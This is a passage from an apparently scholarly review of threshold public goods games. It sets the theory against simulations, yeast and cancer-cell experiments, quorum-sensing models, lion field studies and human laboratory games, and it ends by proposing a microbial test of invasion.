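### When groups compete

With b = 5 and c = 1, a group of five that needs three hunters has an average payoff of 4.4 if three members hunt, 4 if all five hunt and −0.4 if only two hunt. A group with two free riders therefore has a higher average payoff than one in which everyone hunts.

Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, simulated competition between such groups in populations of 10,000 or more. Individuals inherit a probability of contributing, which mutations change slightly. A group with a higher average payoff can replace every member of a rival group with copies of its own members. In some runs individuals also compete, each copying a rival that has a higher payoff with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Rivals come from the whole population or from neighbouring sites on a lattice.

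When only groups competed on the lattice, the average level of contribution settled exactly at the threshold, which was 60 per cent when three of five members had to contribute. Competition between groups therefore selected for just enough hunters to meet the threshold, not for as many as possible. Adding competition between individuals lowered contributions in the well-mixed population but raised them on the lattice, which Boza and Számadó call somewhat counter-intuitive. Free riding persisted in both settings unless everyone was needed.

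Competition between groups also removed the sudden collapse of contributors as costs rose, if every member had to help defend the group. When defence was voluntary and costly, the collapse returned in the well-mixed population but not on the lattice. At intermediate costs, the well-mixed population evolved a division of labour in which some individuals hunted, others defended, and none did both.

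These findings come only from simulations, and they depend on how the model measures a group's strength. With voluntary defence, Boza and Számadó used the average payoff of the members who took part, so one well-fed defender made a group as strong as five equally well-fed defenders would. If the number of defenders also affected the outcome of fights, groups would gain more from additional defenders, and the division of labour might change. The advantage of having some free riders in the hunt also depends on the assumption that additional hunters add nothing once the threshold is met. In a group of five, a fourth hunter would raise the group's average payoff if it increased each member's share of the meat by more than c/5.

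## Tests with microbes, animals and people

To test whether contributors can invade when rare, experimenters have to start a population with almost none and follow it for many generations. To test for a stable mixture, they have to start populations with different shares of contributors and check whether all of them reach the same share. Both tests are possible with microbes, which reproduce within hours and inherit their strategies, but usually not with animals or people. Studies of animals and people therefore mostly show how individuals respond to the threshold, the group size and one another.

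### Yeast that share digested sugar

Yeast cells digest sucrose with invertase, an enzyme they release just outside the cell membrane. About 99 per cent of the resulting glucose and fructose drifts away to other cells. A strain that lacks the invertase gene avoids the burden of making the enzyme and lives on sugar that others release. In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew the two strains together in well-mixed cultures. According to *Games microbes play*, a summary of that work, whichever strain was rare outperformed the other, so the two coexisted.

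In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) tracked mixed cultures of producers and non-producers. They first grew four cultures containing 5 to 50 per cent producers, diluting each 667-fold every day. They then followed 60 cultures with different starting shares of producers and different densities for about 50 generations. Cultures that started dense enough spiralled towards a mixture with 8.6 per cent producers, while sparser ones died out.

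These yeast experiments are strong evidence for a stable mixture of producers and non-producers. Producers persist because they keep 1 per cent of the glucose they make, not because individual cells are pivotal. At equilibrium each microlitre held about 58,000 cells, so no single cell decided whether the culture had enough glucose. The private supply helps producers' growth more than making invertase slows it when producers are rare and glucose is scarce, but not when producers are common and every cell has plenty. In the notation of the threshold game, the gain from contributing alone, d<sub>0</sub>, is positive. The experiments show that contributors can invade when a lone contributor benefits, but not whether they can invade when it doesn't. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* similarly reports that cooperation spread as yeast cells kept more of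 the resource to themselves.

These yeast cultures needed a minimum density to survive. Below it, whole populations died out even though the producers' share was rising. In Károlyi and Scheuring's model of sparse habitats, contributors instead lose to free riders at low density because a lone contributor gets nothing. Yeast producers keep some of the sugar they make, which is enough for them to outcompete non-producers at low density but not enough to save the population.

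Free riders barely reduced the size of a culture but made it more likely to die when dilution rose suddenly. Mixed cultures at equilibrium had less than 10 per cent fewer cells than cultures of producers alone. When Sanchez and Gore diluted six cultures of each kind 32,000-fold for one day, all six producer cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died. When they raised the regular daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived, but all six survived when first kept at 1,333-fold for ten days. In the threshold game too, contributors can survive a stepwise rise in M that would eliminate them if it happened all at once.

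*Games microbes play* also reports that spatial structure always helped the producers, contrary to a theoretical prediction for games of this kind. It is less clear whether such contests happen outside the laboratory. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) found that all 110 wild strains they examined made invertase. They suggest that differences in invertase production between strains may reflect how much sucrose is available locally rather than free riding.

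### Growth factors in cancer cells

Cancer cells provide more direct evidence for an invasion barrier. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (*Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, 2015) compared two lines of mouse pancreatic tumour cells. One line produces insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II), which makes cells multiply faster, and the other lacks the gene for it. The non-producers' growth followed an S-shaped curve as the IGF-II concentration rose. At high concentrations they outgrew the producers, which indicates that production has a cost.

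The experimenters then mixed the two lines in different proportions and varied the amount of serum, a supplement that contains nutrients and growth factors. More serum makes the cells' own IGF-II less valuable, which raises c/b. Producers declined rapidly with 10 per cent serum and increased at low concentrations. At intermediate concentrations the two lines coexisted, except that producers died out in some cultures where they had started at a low share. In measurements over five days, the producers' share likewise fell when they were scarce or very common and rose in between, as expected if producers need a minimum share to spread and then settle into a stable mixture with non-producers.

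Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019), in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, fitted a model to these measurements. With 5 per cent serum, they estimated the barrier at a producer share of 0.235 and the stable share at 0.784. Because nobody had measured how far IGF-II spreads, and therefore how many cells share it, they tried every group size from 4 to 40.

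This gap matters because the two equilibria aren't enough to determine N or M. In the game with a sharp threshold, groups of three that need two contributors have a barrier at 0.225 and a stable share at 0.775 when c/b is 0.35. The equilibria are the same for groups of five that need three when c/b is 0.18, and for groups of 21 that need 11 when c/b is 0.005. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the gain function but doesn't show how many cells must cooperate.

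Adding IGF-II to the medium had much the same effect as adding serum. Archetti and colleagues note that the extra IGF-II might reduce how much the cells themselves have to produce, in effect lowering the threshold M. A lower threshold and a higher cost ratio both reduce the stable share of producers, but they move the barrier in opposite directions. A precise measurement of the barrier could therefore distinguish the two explanations.

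The cell lines came from different mice, so they may differ in more than IGF-II. Only the producers carried the fluorescent marker used for counting, so any harm from the marker would look like harm from producing IGF-II.

Archetti and colleagues suggest that the same dynamics could explain why some tumours return after treatment with drugs that remove growth factors. The tumour would then need more producers, and selection would increase their share until growth recovered. This agrees with the rise in the stable share as the threshold M increases. But a higher threshold also raises the barrier, so a large, sudden reduction in growth factors could leave the producers' share below it. The experiments used cultured cells and didn't test either possibility in animals or patients.

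### Quorum sensing: a model of bacteria that count first

Many bacteria use quorum sensing, in which they release a signal molecule and start making a public good only when the signal is concentrated enough to indicate that many others are nearby. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* (2024) models this behaviour in simulations and reports no new experiments. Its simulated bacteria occupy a grid of 90,000 sites and interact in groups of nine, with thresholds from two to six. Three inherited traits determine whether a cell cooperates, whether it sends extra signals and whether it responds to signals, which gives eight strategies.

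The model assumes that cooperators can't avoid signalling. This is true of bacteria that make nisin, an antibacterial peptide that is both the public good and the signal. Cooperators survived alongside free riders under a wide range of conditions, and selection almost never favoured false signals, even when sending them reduced fitness only slightly. Responding to signals was most useful when the average number of cooperators nearby was close to the threshold but varied a lot from place to place.

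For a rare contributor, quorum sensing resembles an almost complete refund. A lone contributor detects no quorum, stays inactive and bears only the cost of its detection system. In the grid simulations, this cost is between 0.01 and 0.10, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 for cooperation. Free riders avoid even the smaller cost, so in random groups with a threshold of two or more, rare contributors that rely on quorum sensing still decline, but more slowly.

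Laboratory work on quorum sensing in bacteria has shown that free riders can spread among contributors. In an example cited in the model's background, a mutant of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that ignores the signal and doesn't make a shared enzyme reproduces faster than cooperating strains. This doesn't show how contributors spread in the first place.

### Lions: a threshold that nobody has measured

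In a 1995 study of how female lions defend their territory, Robert Heinsohn and Craig Packer played recordings of strange lions to the residents. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) recounts that the same females consistently arrived first while others lagged behind. The leaders seemed to know which companions were laggards but didn't punish them. Heinsohn and Packer also varied the number of simulated intruders. Some females joined in when the group needed them most, while others fell even further behind.

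The study shows that contributors and free riders live side by side, but not that their shares would return to the same level after a disturbance or that lions inherit the tendency to lead. Heinsohn and Packer argued that a pride would lose its territory if too few females led, but they didn't measure how many leaders a pride needs.

Estimates of the threshold for group hunting are also imprecise. Boza and Számadó, whose model uses lions as its main case, cite field accounts in which about four to seven lions must work together to catch difficult prey. The description of hunts in Etosha that inspired the model by Pacheco and colleagues gives a minimum of three. These numbers describe typical hunts, and both models assume a sharp threshold. *Group hunting behaviour of lions* recorded how much individuals took part in 64 communal hunts of four prey species, and classified their behaviour as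 refraining, conforming to what the others did, or pursuing. To find a threshold, researchers would also need to know how the chance of a kill changes when one more member of a group of fixed size joins the hunt.

Lions are also a poor test of the theory for random groups. *A Molecular Genetic Analysis of Kinship and Cooperation in African Lions* (1991) used DNA fingerprinting to show that female companions are always close relatives. Male companions may be unrelated, so they are more informative. Grinnell, Packer and Pusey (1995), in *Cooperation in male lions*, found that males approached the roars of strangers whether or not their companions were kin, and whatever those companions did. They attribute this to mutualism, in which each male benefits directly from taking part. If a male benefits from approaching even when the others hang back, there is no invasion barrier to the behaviour.

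Models predict that large lion prides should hunt inefficiently because their members search the same ground. Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues used Serengeti lions as their case in *Fission-Fusion Group Dynamics and Cooperative Hunting Stabilise Social Carnivore Populations*, and found that splitting into smaller groups and cooperating during hunts could each explain how large prides persist. Neither explanation requires a sharp threshold.

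### People: how the threshold changes behaviour

In a laboratory, experimenters can set N, M, b and c exactly. van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, offered small groups a sum of money if enough members made a fixed contribution. Groups that could talk beforehand chose exactly the required number of contributors and always succeeded. Without talking, 35 per cent of groups fell short, slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than they needed, and just under a third of all groups had exactly enough.

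The groups that talked reached Palfrey and Rosenthal's equilibrium, with exactly M contributors. Random groups in an evolving population can't arrange this. The groups that didn't talk are closer to the evolutionary model, with too few contributors in some groups and too many in others.

Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, varied the threshold from one to four in groups of four, with c/b fixed at 0.4. Eighty people played eight rounds at each threshold, and the experimenters formed new groups at random after every round. The table compares their choices with the equilibria for random groups. (For M = 3 the paper prints a stable share of 0.76, but its equation gives 0.78.)

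| Threshold M | Barrier | Stable share with contributors | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.78 |

People contributed more as the threshold rose, but the increase was less steep than the theory predicts. When all four had to contribute, the share who did reached 90 per cent in the second half of the experiment, moving in the direction the replicator dynamics predict above the barrier. The average was above the barrier at every threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens below it. If half the players had contributed at the start, the replicator dynamics would have led to no contributions at thresholds of three and four. The players' initial expectations may therefore have determined which equilibrium they approached.

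These averages also combine different kinds of player. In a given game, about 26 per cent of people contributed in all eight rounds and 14 per cent in none. The rest contributed in some rounds but not others, so the population included both people with fixed strategies and people who mixed strategies.

Another 80 people played a version in which contributing brought a private gain but caused a shared loss if enough people did it. This reverses the roles of the two choices, so contributing at a threshold of M in the first version should be as common as refraining at a threshold of N−M+1 in the second. Bolle and Spiller found no significant difference in any of the eight comparisons. For example, 36 per cent contributed at M = 1 in the first version, and 33 per cent refrained at M = 4 in the second.

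In 2000, Rachel Croson and Melanie Marks reviewed earlier threshold experiments and proposed a measure called the step return, which is the total value of the good to the group divided by the total contribution required, or Nb/(Mc) here. They found that people contribute more when the step return is higher. In Bolle and Spiller's experiment, it fell from 10 at M = 1 to 2.5 at M = 4, yet the share of contributors doubled. However, the average number of contributors divided by the number required fell from 1.4 to 0.8. Whether a higher threshold encouraged contributions therefore depends on whether one uses the share of contributors or this ratio.

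### Group size, refunds and risk

Experiments on group size agree less well with the theory. In the volunteer's dilemma, the equilibrium predicts that larger groups will more often end up with no volunteer. The studies that Bolle and Spiller review do not show this increase, so people in large groups must volunteer more often than predicted.

People respond too little to group size when everyone has to contribute (M = N). In an experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, described by Bolle and Spiller, groups had two to seven members. Without communication, 37 to 45 per cent of people contributed, regardless of group size. If 40 per cent contribute independently, a pair succeeds 16 per cent of the time and a group of seven less than 0.2 per cent. The invasion barrier rises with N in this case, so learners who start at 40 per cent should give up sooner in larger groups.

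Two further studies in Bolle and Spiller's review found that refunds for failed attempts increase contributions. This fits the prediction that refunds help contributors, but it doesn't show whether refunds let a rare contributor invade.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied the effect of risk in 2008 with 30 groups of six students. Each student began with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If a group collected €120, its members kept the rest of their money. If not, they lost it with a probability that depended on the treatment:

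| Probability of loss after failure | Groups that reached the target | Expected amount kept if nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 |

A student who paid an equal share of the target kept €20, so reaching the target was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk, and even then half the groups failed. Groups succeeded more often when the risk was higher, as in Santos and Pacheco's model, but the students could adjust their contributions from round to round, while the players in that model either contribute or don't.

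*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used a similar game to study group size, communication and types of player. Outcomes improved when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Genuine free riders didn't change their behaviour, so the improvement came from players who were already willing to contribute.

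In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups were almost certain to avoid the danger when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain. This may be partly because a contribution that would be decisive at one threshold is wasted at others. In the threshold game, contributors in groups of five can persist up to a c/b of 0.375 if they know that three are needed, but only up to 0.292 if the number is equally likely to be two, three or four.

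In *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality*, Chessa, Chessa and colleagues (2026) studied 94 pairs of people who sorted recycling in a virtual environment. A pair earned a group reward if its total effort reached a threshold. The experiment varied whether partners first met briefly as avatars, but kept group size at two. Partners who had met as avatars recycled less but earned more overall, because they wasted less effort above the threshold. The study provides evidence about coordination but did not test the effects of N and M.

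### Why human choices don't test genetic invasion

Laboratory players choose their strategies instead of inheriting them, and those who earn more money don't have more offspring as a result. They read the rules, form expectations about others and can change their minds after each round. In Bolle and Spiller's experiment, the odds that a person contributed were about 2.4 times as high if that person had been pivotal in the previous round, even though the next group was new. The players seem to have taken one pivotal round as a sign that another was likely, which a mutant contributor can't do.

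The replicator dynamics can also describe people who copy whoever earns more. But Bolle and Spiller's players learned only how many others had contributed, their own payoff and whether the group had succeeded, so their behaviour reflects learning from their own experience more than imitation of successful strategies. People can also cross a barrier together by agreeing in advance, as the groups of van de Kragt and colleagues did. An experimenter could make human contributors rare by filling most places with computer players that always free ride, but this would still test learning, by showing how quickly people give up contributing.

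### Testing invasion at a threshold above one

A test of genetic invasion would need two strains of microbes that differ only in whether they make a public good. Experimenters would first measure the benefit at each number of contributors and confirm that a lone contributor loses. The yeast strains fail this requirement because a producer keeps some of its own sugar. The microbes would also have to live in many separate groups of known size, for example in small wells or droplets. After each round, experimenters would pool the offspring and form new groups at random, so that the offspring of successful groups didn't compete mainly with their own relatives.

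An experiment could then test the theory for random groups by starting contributors at shares above and below the predicted barrier. With N = 5, M = 3 and c/b = 0.2, contributors that start at 20 per cent should decline, and those that start at 30 per cent should rise towards 76 per cent. At 20 per cent, about 58 of every 1,000 groups would succeed, which is enough to measure the average payoffs. At 1 per cent, only about one group in 100,000 would succeed, so nearly every contributor would contribute and get nothing back.

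Experimenters could use the same strains to test invasion when group members are related, by growing each group from a few founding cells before it produces the good. When contributors are rare, most groups that contain any start with just one. If all founders multiply equally, contributors make up half of a group with two founders and a third of a group with three. If the benefit requires 40 per cent of the cells to contribute and b exceeds c, rare contributors should invade when groups have one or two founders and decline when they have three or more. Uneven growth would make this boundary less sharp, so experimenters would also need to measure the share of contributors in each group when production begins.
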